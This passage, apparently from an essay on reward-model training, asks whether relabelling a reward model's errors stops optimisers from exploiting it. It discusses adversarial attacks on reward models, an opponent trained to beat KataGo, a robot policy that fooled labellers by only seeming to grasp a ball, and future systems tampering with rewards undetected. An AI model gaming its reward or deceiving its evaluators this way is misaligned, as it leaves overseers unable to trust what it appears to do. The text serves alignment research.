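In a simple case it does. In each round, the optimiser picks the output with the highest proxy reward from the five used earlier to illustrate the KL penalty, and a person corrects its score. Output e leads at 1.00 and drops to its true reward of 0.10. Output d then leads at 0.92 and drops to 0.40. Output c leads next, and its label raises it from 0.80 to 0.90, so it stays in front and the best output is found after three labels.

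The loop is worse at finding outputs that the reward model underrates. If c had started with a score of 0.30, the loop would have corrected e and d as before, then settled on b, with a true reward of 0.50, and nobody would have labelled c. This is why ReQueST also has people label behaviour that is unfamiliar or whose reward is uncertain.

There are too many real outputs to correct one at a time, so retraining depends on how well each correction generalises. Some evidence suggests that corrections generalise well. In the 3D arena, performance levelled off after about 250 labelled clips. Adv-RM needed only two rounds of about 1,000 pairs to defeat an attack that had succeeded nearly every time, and policies could then train for much longer. This would be enough for many projects, since the reward model has to last only until the policy stops improving.

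However, a failed attack shows only that one kind of search has stopped working. Adv-RM looks for responses on which two reward models disagree, so it can't find an error that both share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Even a test on 128 prompts with no successes would leave a 95 per cent upper limit of about 2.3 per cent on that attack's success rate, and it wouldn't measure the success rates of other attacks. For example, testing random strings had not revealed the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found. Retraining can also introduce errors, as the slightly worse results with capital letters suggest.

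Go programs are another discouraging precedent. KataGo became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, which constantly exposes and corrects its weaknesses. In 2022 researchers nevertheless trained an opponent that beat it in 97 per cent of games, with less than 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

How hard the remaining errors are to find matters more than how many there are. If each round removed a tenth of the remaining kinds of error, 12 per cent would still be there after 20 rounds. A weak optimiser might never reach any of these, but a stronger one needs to find only one to exploit the reward model. Gao and colleagues' rough formula for retraining also implies slow progress, since each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, $0.69\,\beta d$, to the true reward. On present evidence, relabelling lets a reward model withstand more optimisation,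 but not an unlimited amount.

The loop also depends on the first instance of an error being harmless enough to learn from. Errors in a chatbot's draft usually are, but a capable planner could carry out a harmful plan that no earlier policy had tried before anyone had labelled anything like it. Reviewing imagined behaviour helps if the trajectory model predicts the plan's consequences correctly and the search happens to find it.

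The labeller's mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose output d looks so convincing that the person gives it 0.95. The loop corrects e, stops at d, and never reaches the best output. Labellers made this kind of mistake with the simulated robot hand that only seemed to be grasping a ball.

Using a language model as the labeller doesn't remove the problem. Human annotators judged 83 per cent of the attacks on one reward model successful. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 71 per cent of its test cases as successful attacks, but Llama 405B labelled only 24 per cent that way. The samples differed, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but Bukharin and colleagues warn that the attacks may fool the judges as well as the reward models.

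Rahtz and colleagues expect that future systems may tamper with their rewards in ways people can't recognise, and Reddy and colleagues raise the same difficulty for long tasks such as running a public transport system. Both suggest using AI to help people judge complex behaviour. Without better judgement, retraining can make the reward model match its labellers more closely, but the optimiser can still exploit the labellers' own errors.
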